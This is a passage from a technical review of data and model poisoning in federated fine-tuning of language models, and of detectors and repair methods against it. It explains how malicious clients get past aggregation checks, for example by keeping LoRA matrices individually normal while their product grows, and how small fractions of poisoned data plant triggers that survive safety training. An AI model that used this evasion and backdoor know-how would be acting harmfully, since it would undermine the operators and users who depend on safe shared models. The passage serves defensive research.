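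Krum cannot do even this with three updates. Blanchard and colleagues guarantee its behaviour only if the number of updates $n$ and the number of attackers $f$ satisfy $n > 2f + 2$, so a server needs at least five updates per round to tolerate one attacker. With $n = 3$ and $f = 1$, each score is the sum of the distances to 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbours. Every score is therefore zero, and the published rule breaks the tie by choosing the client with the smallest identifier. Any version of Krum that selects on better grounds departs from the rule that Blanchard and colleagues analysed. The ten updates compared in the similarity map do not meet the condition either, because four of the clients were malicious and $n$ would have to exceed 2 × 4 + 2 = 10.

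Any rule that needs the number of attackers in advance has a related problem. Ye and colleagues criticise Krum and DnC because an operator would rarely know this number. Even knowing it would not be enough when clients are sampled at random, because a federation with exactly three attackers can have anywhere from none to three in a given round. If the server always discards one of three updates, it discards an honest one in at least 29.2% of rounds, possibly one that teaches the model to refuse.

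Ye and colleagues also varied the number of attackers among the ten clients, using WildChat and BeaverTails. The last three columns give the Rule safety rate.

| Attackers | Rounds with an attacker | Rounds with a malicious majority | FedAvg | Krum | DnC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0% | 54.81% | 47.69% | 47.88% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 6.7% | 36.15% | 53.08% | 56.73% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 18.3% | 38.65% | 40.00% | 41.15% |
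| 4 | 83.3% | 33.3% | 34.04% | 36.92% | 34.23% |

With two attackers, Krum scored 16.93 points higher than FedAvg, and DnC scored 20.58 points higher. With one attacker, both scored about 7 points lower than FedAvg. The rules may help most when attackers are often present but seldom in the majority, and do harm when the updates they discard are mostly honest. But this would not explain why both rules produced a safer model with two attackers than with one. Random variation between runs probably accounts for some of the differences.

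The trimmed mean shows roughly how large this variation is. With three updates, it is the same as the median if it drops the highest and lowest value of each parameter, and the same as FedAvg's plain average if it drops nothing. Yet in the main experiments its Rule rate differed from FedAvg's by up to 3.85 points and from the median's by up to 8.08. Whichever rule it matched, two runs of the same rule can evidently differ by about 4 points, and many of the gains and losses in the main experiments are no larger than that.

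If all ten clients uploaded in every round, Krum's condition would hold for three attackers, since 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, which is less than 10. However, the guarantee also assumes that honest clients draw their examples from the same source and that their updates are close together. For ten updates and three attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true average to be less than about 11% of that average's length. Updates from clients with different kinds of conversations are unlikely to be that close.

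The guarantee also ensures only that training still moves in roughly the right direction, not that the model stays safe. The proof allows Krum to select a malicious update if it lies near the honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues were considering faulty or hostile machines that would stop a model from learning. A client that wants the model to learn normally and also to answer harmful requests might satisfy the guarantee in full.

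### Averaging A and B separately

LoRA adds another weakness because the server usually combines the matrices $A$ and $B$ separately, even though only their product $BA$ changes the model.

In the simplest case, each matrix is a single number. Client 1 uploads $b = 3$ and $a = 0$, and client 2 uploads $b = 0$ and $a = 3$. Both products are 0, so neither client's update would change the model on its own. The server averages the $b$ values and the $a$ values separately and gets 1.5 for each. The product of these averages is 2.25, so the combined update does change the model.

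For $K$ clients with equal weight, the difference between averaging the products and multiplying the averages is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k B_k A_k - \bar{B}\bar{A} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (B_k - \bar{B})(A_k - \bar{A})$$

where $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ are the averages. In the example, both terms of the sum are 1.5 × (−1.5) = −2.25, so the difference is −2.25. Ordinary training keeps it much smaller. All clients start a round from the same $A$ and $B$, so their matrices stay close to the averages, and the formula multiplies one small deviation by another. If each matrix deviates from its average by 1%, the error is around 0.01% of the product.

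The greater risk is that a server may also check $A$ and $B$ separately, and so miss an update whose product is abnormally large. Suppose each matrix is a single number, $a$ or $b$. Half the honest clients upload $b = 2$ and $a = 0.1$, and the other half upload $b = 0.1$ and $a = 2$, so every honest product is 0.2. A client that uploads $b = 2$ and $a = 2$ passes any check on the individual numbers, because half the honest clients upload the same $b$ and the other half upload the same $a$. But its product is 4, which is 20 times the honest value.

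*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gradient Assembly Poisoning, a model poisoning attack that exploits this gap. The malicious clients set their matrices directly, keep each one within the normal range, and gradually steer the shared model towards a target prepared in advance. In the experiments, two of ten clients were malicious, and all ten took part in every round. They used Dolly, a public set of 15,000 instructions, to train three sizes of LLaMA as well as ChatGLM-6B and GPT-2.

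Dong and colleagues tried three detectors against the attack, and all three missed nearly all of the malicious clients. FoolsGold identified 1.2% of them. A limit on the size of the matrices and a method that looks for unusual directions in the updates both identified none.

The effect varied by model and was largest in ChatGLM-6B. Its BLEU score, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer, fell from 0.76 to 0.57. Its perplexity, which is higher for less fluent text, rose from 21.3 to 70.1, and the number of grammar errors more than tripled. In LLaMA-33B, perplexity doubled but the BLEU score stayed at 0.81.

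LLaMA-13B's BLEU score falls from 0.83 to 0.71 in the main text but rises from 0.77 to 0.83 in the results table. The abstract gives the maximum BLEU reduction as 14.5%, which matches the fall in the text, but ChatGLM-6B's score falls by 25% in the table.

These measurements concern the quality of the text and do not show whether the models became more willing to answer harmful requests. The closest result is a rise from 1.4% to 6.6% in the share of LLaMA-7B's responses that Dong and colleagues classed as openly malicious, but the test instructions were ordinary and the attackers were aiming for wrong answers. The method does not depend on what the prepared matrices do, so in principle attackers could use it to make a model comply with harmful requests, but Dong and colleagues did not test this. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*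 (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise measures lost accuracy, of up to 26% on text classification. Its attack uses a graph of the relations between honest updates to generate malicious ones that distance and similarity checks miss.

The remedy that Dong and colleagues propose is to check the product $BA$ as well as the separate matrices. They warn that this gives up some of LoRA's efficiency, since the product of two rank-32 matrices for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer has 64 times as many numbers as the matrices themselves. But a server that only wants to compare clients does not need to write the product out. Distances and cosine similarities depend on inner products between updates, and for clients $i$ and $j$ these are

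$$\langle B_i A_i,\, B_j A_j \rangle = \text{tr}\left(B_i^\top B_j \, A_j A_i^\top\right)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $B_i^\top B_j$ and $A_j A_i^\top$ are both only 32 by 32. The server could therefore run Krum or FoolsGold on the products at moderate cost, and the clients would upload nothing extra.

The server can also average the products directly. Placing the clients' weighted $B$ matrices side by side and stacking their $A$ matrices gives two larger matrices whose product is exactly the weighted average of the clients' products. The combined update has a higher rank, up to 96 for three clients at rank 32, so the server must compress it or merge it into the base model before the next round. Alternatively, the clients can share one frozen $A$ and train only $B$. The factor $A_k - \bar{A}$ is then zero for every client, so averaging is exact, but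 each client has fewer parameters to train.

Any of these changes would let the server see accurately what each client does to the model, but none would stop a client that trains normally on harmful answers. Its $A$, its $B$ and their product all come from ordinary training, so whether a rule that compares whole products could detect it would still depend on how much the honest clients differ from one another.

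## Detectors built for language-model updates

Robust aggregation looks for updates that differ from the rest, without using examples of malicious ones. A server can instead train a classifier on labelled examples, as in Safe-FedLLM (Tao et al., ACL, July 2026). With three of ten clients training on harmful answers, its best variant raised Llama3.1-8B's MD-Judge safety rate from 14.81% to 77.12%, about the same as without attackers. However, it relies on the clients to run part of the check honestly. Two other detectors from 2026, FedGraph and FedLNS, need no labelled examples, but their developers tested them on different attacks. All three need access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

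### Safe-FedLLM's probe

Before federated training begins, the operator simulates a federation in which half the clients are malicious. It labels the LoRA updates from the first ten rounds as honest or malicious and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. The probe reads only the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer. It takes the change in these matrices since the start of the client's local training, as one long vector $x$, and computes

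$$s = \sigma\left(a^\top \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} + c\right)$$

Here $a$ and $c$ are learned, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $s$ is the estimated probability that the update is malicious. This is ordinary logistic regression. Dividing by the length of $x$ makes the score depend only on the update's direction, not its size. The detector classifies an update as malicious if its score is 0.8 or more.

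Tao and colleagues turn the scores into a weight $w_i$ for each client $i$ in three different ways.

| Variant | What the probe reads | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Step | The change after each of the ten local training steps | The share of steps classified as honest, with older rounds counting for less |
| Client | The final change only | One minus a rescaled score, averaged over the client's rounds |
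| Shadow | Each step of a second set of LoRA matrices, which the client trains only for this check | $(1-\rho)^7$, where $\rho$ is the share of steps classified as malicious |

The server then combines the updates as in FedAvg, but multiplies each client's number of examples $n_i$ by its weight:

$$W^{(r+1)} = W^{(r)} + \sum_{i \in S_r} \frac{n_i w_i}{\sum_{j \in S_r} n_j w_j}\, \Delta W_i$$

$W^{(r)}$ is the shared model in round $r$, $S_r$ is the set of sampled clients, and $\Delta W_i$ is client $i$'s update. Suppose three clients hold 500 examples each, and the shadow variant flags none of the first client's ten steps, one of the second's and all ten of the third's. Their weights are 1, $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$ and 0, so they contribute 68%, 32% and 0% of the combined update. A single false alarm in ten steps therefore roughly halves an honest client's weight.

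If all three sampled clients are malicious and have a weight of 0.01, the division in the formula still lets each contribute a third of the update. The server therefore skips the round and keeps the old model if the average weight is below 0.2. With three clients per round, one honest client with a weight of 1 keeps the average above this threshold, so the server skips only rounds in which all three look malicious. When 30% of clients are malicious, this happens in fewer than 1% of rounds.

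The client variant is more lenient because its rescaling never lowers a client's weight below about 0.13, even at the probe's maximum confidence. In a round with two malicious clients and one honest one, the attackers would together keep about 21% of the influence.

### Results on two models

The next table gives MD-Judge safety rates. In every row except the first, which has no attack, three of the ten clients were malicious and trained on BeaverTails.

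| Method | Llama3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat | Llama3.1-8B, WildChat | Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 75.77% | 53.85% | 96.15% | 95.00% |
| FedAvg | 14.81% | 7.88% | 44.23% | 37.69% |
| Multi-Krum | 20.58% | 4.42% | 59.04% | 60.96% |
| FoolsGold | 18.08% | 7.69% | 60.96% | 57.88% |
| Step | 76.35% | 52.50% | 58.46% | 72.12% |
| Client | 65.96% | 54.81% | 56.73% | 75.77% |
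| Shadow | 77.12% | 51.35% | 96.92% | 95.96% |

On Llama3.1-8B, all three variants restored most or all of the safety the attack had removed, while Multi-Krum gained less than six points at best. On Qwen2.5-7B with LMSYS-Chat, the step and client variants did no better than Multi-Krum or FoolsGold, and only the shadow variant worked well. Robust aggregation failed almost completely on the Llama models but not on every model, since Multi-Krum helped Qwen2.5-7B much more than Llama3.1-8B.

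Under attack, Llama3.1-8B was no less helpful with the shadow variant than with FedAvg, with MT-1 scores of 3.20 and 3.18 on LMSYS-Chat. On WildChat, the step variant scored 3.02, lower than FedAvg's 3.95 under attack and 4.17 without an attack. Tao and colleagues do not explain the lower score.

With five malicious clients, the shadow variant still gave Llama3.1-8B a safety rate of 75.38% on LMSYS-Chat, but only 41.54% on WildChat. Missed attackers are unlikely to explain the lower WildChat figure, since the probe flagged over 99% of the malicious steps. The model probably learned fewer refusals because only five honest clients contributed safety data, instead of the ten in the federation without an attack, and even perfect detection cannot replace the missing data.

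Tao and colleagues also measured detection directly. With three malicious clients on LMSYS-Chat, the shadow variant flagged every malicious step and no honest ones. The client variant flagged every malicious update but also 7.5% of the honest ones. With two malicious clients, 30% of the updates it flagged came from honest clients.

These rates match a count of 60 updates, the number the server receives in the first 20 rounds, so they provide little evidence about detection in the remaining 80 rounds. The shadow variant's high safety rate after 100 rounds suggests that this variant kept working during those later rounds.

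Training took 2 hours 40 minutes with any of the variants, only 5 minutes longer than with FedAvg. But the shadow variant doubled the number of LoRA parameters each client trains, and the reported graphics memory rose from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes, more than many clients would have.

### Whether malicious updates can be told apart

Tao and colleagues say that honest and malicious updates can be separated, while Ye and colleagues found no visible grouping when they compared updates at round 100. Both findings can be right because the two teams looked for different things.

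Ye and colleagues measured the similarity between whole updates without using labels. Such a measure can miss a clear difference in a single direction, which a probe can learn to find from labelled examples. Tao and colleagues' tests support this explanation. On Llama3.1-8B, none of the seven unsupervised methods they tried came close to restoring safety, although the probe worked on the same kind of updates.

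The probe also uses only one layer, so variation in the other layers cannot obscure the signal. Its training examples come from the first ten rounds, when harmful data probably changes the model more than it does by round 100. The honest clients in Tao and colleagues' federations had less varied data than those in Ye and colleagues' similarity test.

Tao and colleagues' plot of the separated groups is much weaker evidence of separability than the probe's accuracy on new updates. The plot is based on linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to choose the directions in which the groups differ most. On Llama3.1-8B, the number of trained parameters implies that $x$ has about 41,000 entries. If the simulated federation was the same size as the real one, it produced around 300 training examples. With so many more dimensions than examples, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups,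 even if the labels are assigned at random.

The probe could have reached that accuracy by recognising the datasets rather than harmfulness. The honest examples came from LMSYS-Chat and WildChat, and the malicious ones from BeaverTails and generated attack data. These collections also differ in topic, length and style. A useful test would include an honest client whose data consists mostly of harmful requests paired with refusals. If the probe reacted to the topic, it would exclude the client that contributes most to safety.

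### Limits of the probe

The probe becomes less precise as training proceeds. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the falling learning rate and to changes in the shared model, which make later updates differ from those in the probe's training data. They therefore stop updating the step and client weights after round 20, so the server cannot respond if a client's behaviour changes later. The server must also have assessed every client by then, which is easy with ten clients but not with many. If it sampled three of 100 clients per round, more than half would not have taken part in the first 20 rounds.

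The shadow variant avoids this problem by keeping the second set of LoRA matrices separate from the shared model and training it at a constant learning rate. But the client trains this set on its own machine, and the method doesn't prove that the client used the same data for both sets. The best results in the table therefore depend on malicious clients cooperating with the check. The step variant has a similar weakness, because in ordinary FedAvg the server receives only the result of the last step, so the client would have to report the intermediate results truthfully. Only the client variant works entirely on what the server already receives.

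Tao and colleagues also assume that the clients' LoRA matrices start from the same random values as those used to train the probe. The reason follows from the gradient. Leaving out LoRA's scaling constant, the loss $L$ changes with $B$ as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\, A^\top$$

The same data therefore moves $B$ in a different direction if $A$ starts from different random values. Tao and colleagues expect matching starting values to be hard to guarantee in practice, although a server that trains its own probe could send the same starting matrices to every client. Sharing a ready-made probe between operators would be harder. Each base model also needs its own probe, because different models produce different patterns of updates.

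The attack data in the tests came from the same two collections as the probe's training data, although Tao and colleagues excluded overlapping examples. They did not test backdoors, induced refusals, harmful data from a new source, or an attacker who knows how the detector works. The malicious clients trained normally and did not try to avoid the probe.

### FedGraph

Chen and colleagues designed FedGraph to detect backdoors without labelled examples. They expect honest clients with different data to produce varied updates, and attackers who share a goal to produce similar ones. An attacker's update may look ordinary by itself but be unusually similar to other attackers' updates.

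The server draws a graph in which each client is a point, and links two clients if their updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers:

- degree, the number of clients it is linked to
- betweenness, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others
- closeness, how near it is to all the others in the graph

A clustering algorithm looks for a group of more than half the clients whose descriptions are similar. Clients outside the group get no weight.

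In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, four attackers were linked to one another and six honest clients were linked to nobody. The three numbers describing each honest client were all zero, so the six formed the majority group even though their updates differed. In another example, the honest clients were all linked to one another, and so were the attackers. FedGraph can handle both cases because it keeps the larger group and does not penalise similarity itself. With ten clients, the group needs at least six members, so when four are malicious, an all-honest group must include every honest client.

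Chen and colleagues tested five kinds of trigger on three models. Ten clients took part in every round, and four were malicious. The attackers poisoned half their data and enlarged their updates by 20%. The table gives the attack success rate with the trigger present, averaged over the five kinds, under FedAvg and with FedGraph.

| Attacker's goal | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
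| Harmful answers | 47% → 7% | 32% → 0% | 43% → 9% |
| Insulting replies | 68% → 0% | 34% → 0% | 24% → 1% |
| Refusals | 61% → 7% | 56% → 2% | 32% → 1% |
| Wrong sentiment labels | 72% → 41% | 70% → 39% | 61% → 42% |

According to the abstract, FedGraph reduces attack success to below 10%, but it did not do so on the sentiment task. The remaining errors there probably do not come from the backdoor, because Llama-2-7B-Chat with FedGraph gave the attacker's label about 40% of the time with or without the trigger.

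FedGraph found the attackers without labels in the harmful-answer tests, but this was an easier case than the one Ye and colleagues studied, so the results need not conflict. FedGraph's honest clients trained on refusals of AdvBench requests, while the attackers trained on compliance with the same kind of request, so their updates directly opposed each other. In Ye and colleagues' federations, most of the honest data consisted of ordinary conversations.

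On average, FedGraph identified 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones, but these figures come only from the insult attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the same test, two older clustering defences, FLAME and FreqFed, did worse than excluding clients at random, because they found fewer than a quarter of the malicious updates and excluded about half of the honest ones.

FedGraph looks for agreement between attackers, so it should struggle when there is only one. It detected a lone attacker just 30% to 40% of the time, though the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time. With three attackers and a trigger based on the current year, it detected only 17% of malicious updates, and the attack succeeded 34% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence.

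Chen and colleagues argue that attackers who try to escape detection must use fewer clients or less poisoned data, which weakens the attack. They tested this by varying these two quantities, but did not test attackers who deliberately make their updates differ from one another. The argument may also depend on the length of training, which was at most 20 rounds. In the 100-round federation that Zhao and colleagues studied, poisoning 2% of each client's data was enough for a success rate above 70%.

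In the test of general usefulness, the perplexity was 353 with FedGraph and 255,749 with FedAvg. Choosing every token at random from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 would give a perplexity of 32,000, so either the FedAvg model did worse than guessing or something was wrong with the measurement. A comparison with this baseline therefore does not show that FedGraph preserves usefulness.

FedGraph compares every pair of clients, so its computation time grows roughly with the square of their number. With 50 clients, it lengthened each round by about 20%, from 3.15 to 3.78 seconds. Chen and colleagues expect a similar percentage in practice, but their clients trained for only two steps per round. The comparison takes the same 0.6 seconds however long the clients train, so with ten steps the increase would be about 4%.

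### FedLNS

Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FedLNS*, describe a detector that reads only the normalisation layers, a tiny part of the model. The server records how each client changed these layers and keeps the latest record for every client it has seen. For each parameter, it calculates the median of the recorded changes, $m$, and their typical distance from the median, $d$. It then expresses a client's change $s$ as

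$$z = \frac{s - m}{d}$$

Values far from zero are unusual for the federation. A statistical test determines whether the clients in the current round form one group or two. If there are two, the server keeps the group closer to the median.

Robust aggregation can fail when the server samples few clients, because attackers may be a majority in that round. FedLNS addresses this by using its stored records to compare the sampled clients with the wider federation, where attackers are a minority. It also doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers. Its disadvantage is a delayed start, since in the main experiments the server left the model unchanged until it had records for 100 of the 200 clients.

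Li and colleagues tested FedLNS on small GPT-, BERT- and LLaMA-style models trained from scratch. The malicious clients replaced every word the model was supposed to predict with a random one. When 40% of clients did this, the GPT-style model's perplexity was 1,282 with FedLNS and 1,450 with the best alternative. The largest improvement in the study came when the clients' data differed more, with a perplexity of 1,287 for FedLNS and 1,580 for the best alternative.

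This attack damages the model's general quality and does not target its safety. The reported measures, perplexity and prediction entropy, cannot show whether a model refuses harmful requests, because a model that answers such requests fluently and confidently could score well on both. Random targets also conflict with honest training far more than unaligned data does, so they should be easier to detect.

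FedLNS would need changes to work in most federations for instruction tuning. Ordinary LoRA freezes the normalisation layers, so their recorded changes would all be zero unless clients trained these layers as well. Li and colleagues also exclude attackers who imitate honest clients' normalisation changes, leaving them to future work.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

Safe-FedLLM needs each client's $B$ matrices, FedGraph needs the similarity of every pair of updates, and FedLNS needs each client's normalisation changes. Secure aggregation hides all of this from the server, which sees only the sum of the updates. The server also could not apply Safe-FedLLM's weights, because it cannot multiply one update by 0 and another by 1 after they have been added.

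Encryption that allows arithmetic on hidden numbers has the same effect if the server can decrypt only the total. *FedShield-LLM* (2025) combines LoRA updates this way and describes the overhead as moderate.

Giving up secure aggregation puts users' privacy at risk, because LoRA updates can reveal training text. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack that recovers this text from LoRA gradients. The attack still succeeded in a test with secure aggregation, because a dishonest server sent different models to different users. Secure aggregation therefore does not guarantee privacy against a server that breaks the rules, but it stops an honest-but-curious server from reading each upload. Clipping, which limits the size of the gradients, defeated the attack.

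Each possible compromise has a drawback. Clients could run the detector themselves and report the result, but malicious clients could lie. Cryptographic protocols can verify parts of the process. *When the Aggregator Cheats* describes one, ELSA, which checks that the aggregation is correct, but warns that such protocols still add heavy overhead for models with billions of parameters. LoRA should reduce this overhead, since clients upload millions of numbers instead of billions.

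Clients could also reveal only the part of the update that the detector uses. For Safe-FedLLM on Llama3.1-8B, this is about 1.2% of the LoRA parameters. But even a small part of an update may leak private text, and the server could not confirm that the hidden part came from the same training run.

Another option is to add up updates in small groups and have the server compare the sums. Suppose 100 clients form 20 groups of five. If two clients are malicious, the server has to discard at most two groups, which contain no more than eight honest updates. If 30 are malicious, only about three groups would be free of attackers, and the server would have to discard the rest. Adding five updates together also dilutes the signal from a single attacker.

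In principle, a server could compute Safe-FedLLM's score on encrypted updates, because the score is mostly a weighted sum. A separate party would hold the key and reveal only the score. Tao and colleagues did not test an encrypted version of Safe-FedLLM's probe. FedGraph would be harder to adapt because it multiplies pairs of encrypted updates.

The right choice depends on whom the participants trust. Ten hospitals might reasonably let the server inspect their updates if a contract restricts what it may do with them. The loss of privacy would be harder to justify for millions of phone users who have no such contract with the operator.

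## Repairing the model after aggregation

If the server can make the combined model safe again, it does not need to find the attacker. Ye and colleagues propose a post-hoc defence, in which the server fine-tunes the model on its own safety data after federated training. Unlike the detectors, this defence needs only the combined model, so it works with secure aggregation. In one of their main tests, it raised the MD-Judge safety rate from 25.96% to 84.23%, compared with 66.15% in a federation without attackers.

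Safety data teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so the defence may do nothing about an attack that changes some other behaviour.

### Three sources of repair data

The repair data combines aligned data, which teaches refusal, with ordinary instructions and helpful answers, which are meant to preserve the model's usefulness. Ye and colleagues compare three ways of getting this data, which differ in how much outside help the server needs.

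- **Level 1:** the server samples examples from an existing dataset.
- **Level 2:** an outside language model writes the examples. Ye and colleagues used Mistral.
- **Level 3:** the model under repair writes its own examples.

Levels 2 and 3 follow the same procedure. The server prompts the writing model for harmful questions that a malicious user might ask and ordinary questions that a curious user might ask. The model answers the ordinary questions directly. For each harmful question, the server adds a reminder that the question is dangerous and requests a safe response. The repair set pairs that response with the question alone, so the repaired model learns to respond safely without the reminder.

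The server trains the final LoRA matrices on 1,000 of these examples for 500 steps. This is half the 1,000 steps of local training that the shared model had gone through during federation (100 rounds of ten), though Ye and colleagues describe it as "a few" steps.

### What each level restored

The next table gives the results for the four main attacks. Each cell shows the MD-Judge rate, the Rule rate and the MT-1 helpfulness score.

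| | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.15 / 82.88 / 4.19 | 66.15 / 82.88 / 4.19 | 43.27 / 79.04 / 4.75 | 43.27 / 79.04 / 4.75 |
| Attack, no repair | 25.96 / 49.81 / 4.14 | 11.35 / 43.27 / 4.19 | 12.31 / 38.65 / 4.54 | 5.78 / 30.58 / 4.40 |
| Level 1 | 44.23 / 68.65 / 4.11 | 34.32 / 71.15 / 4.19 | 17.50 / 57.31 / 4.85 | 13.27 / 50.38 / 4.61 |
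| Level 2 | 84.23 / 77.31 / 4.23 | 83.08 / 78.08 / 4.18 | 82.12 / 82.12 / 4.33 | 72.50 / 77.12 / 4.13 |
| Level 3 | 72.88 / 62.69 / 3.73 | 72.69 / 75.96 / 3.89 | 57.69 / 51.54 / 4.39 | 62.12 / 58.08 / 4.33 |

Level 1 recovered less than half of the lost MD-Judge safety on LMSYS-Chat and about a fifth on WildChat. Level 2 raised the MD-Judge rate well above that of the unattacked model in all four cases. It reduced helpfulness by a negligible amount on LMSYS-Chat and by between 0.2 and 0.3 points on WildChat. Level 3 reduced helpfulness more on LMSYS-Chat, where the MT-1 score fell from 4.14 to 3.73 after the BeaverTails attack.

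In every case, Level 3 left the model safer than the unattacked one as measured by MD-Judge, but 7 to 28 points less safe as measured by Rule. Part of the shortfall on Rule is probably due to wording, because a model that has learned to explain why an act is illegal may never use one of the refusal phrases that Rule checks for. In the first column, MD-Judge must have rated at least 10% of the responses safe even though they contained no such phrase. The reward model scores Level 3 above the unattacked model on LMSYS-Chat and below it on WildChat.

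The Level 2 data contains the same harmful questions as the generated attack data, with refusals in place of compliant answers. This overlap could have given the repair an unfair advantage against that attack. But Level 2 did at least as well against attacks using BeaverTails, whose questions come from elsewhere, so the overlap does not explain its success.

Level 2 also worked when Ye and colleagues changed the federated setup. It raised the MD-Judge rate to 80.77% with 50 clients and 82.12% with 100. With one to four attackers among ten clients, the Rule rate stayed between 74% and 82% after repair but fell as low as 34% without it. When Mistral-7B replaced Llama2-7B as the shared model, repair raised the Rule rate from 45.77% to 89.04%, almost the same as without an attack.

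Robust aggregation added little to the repair. Ye and colleagues applied Level 2 after FedAvg and after each of the six robust rules, and the MD-Judge rate was between 82% and 88% afterwards in all seven cases. Krum had the highest rate before repair and the lowest after it.

All these safety rates come from AdvBench, whose prompts request harmful content directly. A repaired model could still fail when a user rephrases the request or sets up a role-play. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that preference training can teach superficial refusal templates that fail against such prompts. Ye and colleagues also did not measure needless refusals, which would show up in MT-1 scores only if they affected answers to its general questions.

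### Why an outside model helps

At Level 3, the damaged model generates the data used to repair it. If it complies with a harmful request despite the reminder, its harmful answer enters the repair set as an example of safe behaviour. An outside chat model that the attackers have not tampered with should make this mistake less often.

Ye and colleagues' repairs of a federation without attackers support this explanation. These used WildChat.

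| Repair | MD-Judge, no attack | MD-Judge, BeaverTails attack | MD-Judge, generated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.27% | 12.31% | 5.78% |
| Level 1 | 41.35% | 17.50% | 13.27% |
| Level 2 | 74.62% | 82.12% | 72.50% |
| Level 3 | 69.62% | 57.69% | 62.12% |

Level 2's lead over Level 3 was 5 points without an attack, but 24 and 10 points after the two attacks. An outside model therefore seems to help mainly because the attack has made the shared model worse at writing.

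Even so, Level 3 worked surprisingly well. After the BeaverTails attack, the WildChat model responded safely to about one harmful request in eight. Training it on data it had generated itself raised that to more than half. The model could evidently still produce safe responses and needed only the reminder to do so, which fits the earlier evidence that harmful fine-tuning does not erase knowledge of what a safe response looks like.

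### Whether the clients' safety data still matters

With Level 2, the honest clients' refusals made no clear difference to the final safety rate. The unattacked model ended at 74.62%, between the two attacked models, so nearly all of the final safety must have come from the repair data. With Levels 1 and 3, the unattacked model ended safer than the attacked ones, so the clients' training still affected final safety.

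A server with access to a good outside model could therefore supply general safety training itself and rely on the clients for everything else. It would still need the clients' data, because when Ye and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on the generated data alone, the model was safer but less helpful than one trained on ordinary client data.

This conclusion applies to harmful requests that anyone could think of. In a federation of hospitals, the difficult cases might involve drug combinations or forged prescriptions, and the hospitals would have far more knowledge of these than the server or a general chat model. The server would also adopt the outside model's refusal standards, which may not suit specialists such as the toxicologist in the earlier example.

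### The cost in task accuracy

Li and colleagues tested repair in the medical federation where the attackers left after five rounds. The honest clients stopped at round 11, and three new clients then trained the model on AI-written conversations about declining harmful requests. Within four rounds, the attack success rate fell from as much as 65% to below 10%.

Repair lowered LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy by up to 3% in medicine and 20% in mathematics. The large loss was therefore in a subject nobody in that federation was training, although Li and colleagues write in their abstract that repair "significantly sacrifices" accuracy on the target task, which was medicine. An operator who wanted only a medical assistant might accept this loss, but one who wanted to keep the chat model's other abilities would not.

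Repair does not always reduce capability this much. In Ye and colleagues' federation with programming data, Level 2 raised the MD-Judge rate from 7.50% to 87.88%, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 14.63% to 17.68%, slightly above the unattacked model's 17.07%. Their repair set included ordinary instructions, whereas Li and colleagues' contained only safety conversations. Li and colleagues' federation also used a much higher learning rate. Either difference could explain why their model lost more capability.

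A much smaller repair may be enough for a model that already refused harmful requests before the attack. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired chat models by training them for ten epochs on a single example, a harmful question paired with a short refusal. They searched 256 candidates for the example that would best restore the original model's behaviour on harmful questions without changing behaviour on the task. The next table shows three chat models that they had fine-tuned on school mathematics mixed with 100 harmful examples.

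| Model | Attack success: original | After fine-tuning | After repair | Mathematics accuracy before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 1.5% | 93.6% | 0.0% | 84.7% → 84.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 97.0% | 17.3% | 51.2% → 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 96.4% | 10.0% | 80.3% → 80.2% |

In each case, the model ended slightly safer than it was originally, with almost no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the gradients that restore safety, which lie in a few directions in parameter space and point almost opposite to the gradients from harmful data, so a small update in those directions undoes most of the damage.

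These tests were not federated, and all three models had been safe to begin with. One example would probably do little for Ye and colleagues' Llama2-7B, which started without safety training and had to learn to refuse harmful requests during federated tuning.

### Whether repair removes a backdoor

A backdoor is a harder test of repair because the server does not know the trigger, so its repair data will almost certainly not contain it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how later safety training affects a backdoor planted earlier. Its experiments used Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, trained on one party's machines rather than through federated learning.

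The first stage was instruction tuning on 20,000 general examples and 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. The attacker added a trigger to some of these requests and replaced the refusals with compliant answers. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The second stage was preference training on human judgements about harmlessness, with either DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that here used a separate model of human preferences to reward responses.

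When the preference data was clean, both methods reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero in every model, and neither required knowing the trigger.

Sanderson and colleagues then also poisoned the second stage by swapping the preferred and rejected responses wherever the trigger appeared. These are the results for Qwen3 1.7B with DPO.

| Refusals poisoned in stage one | Preference pairs poisoned in stage two | Attack success |
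|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

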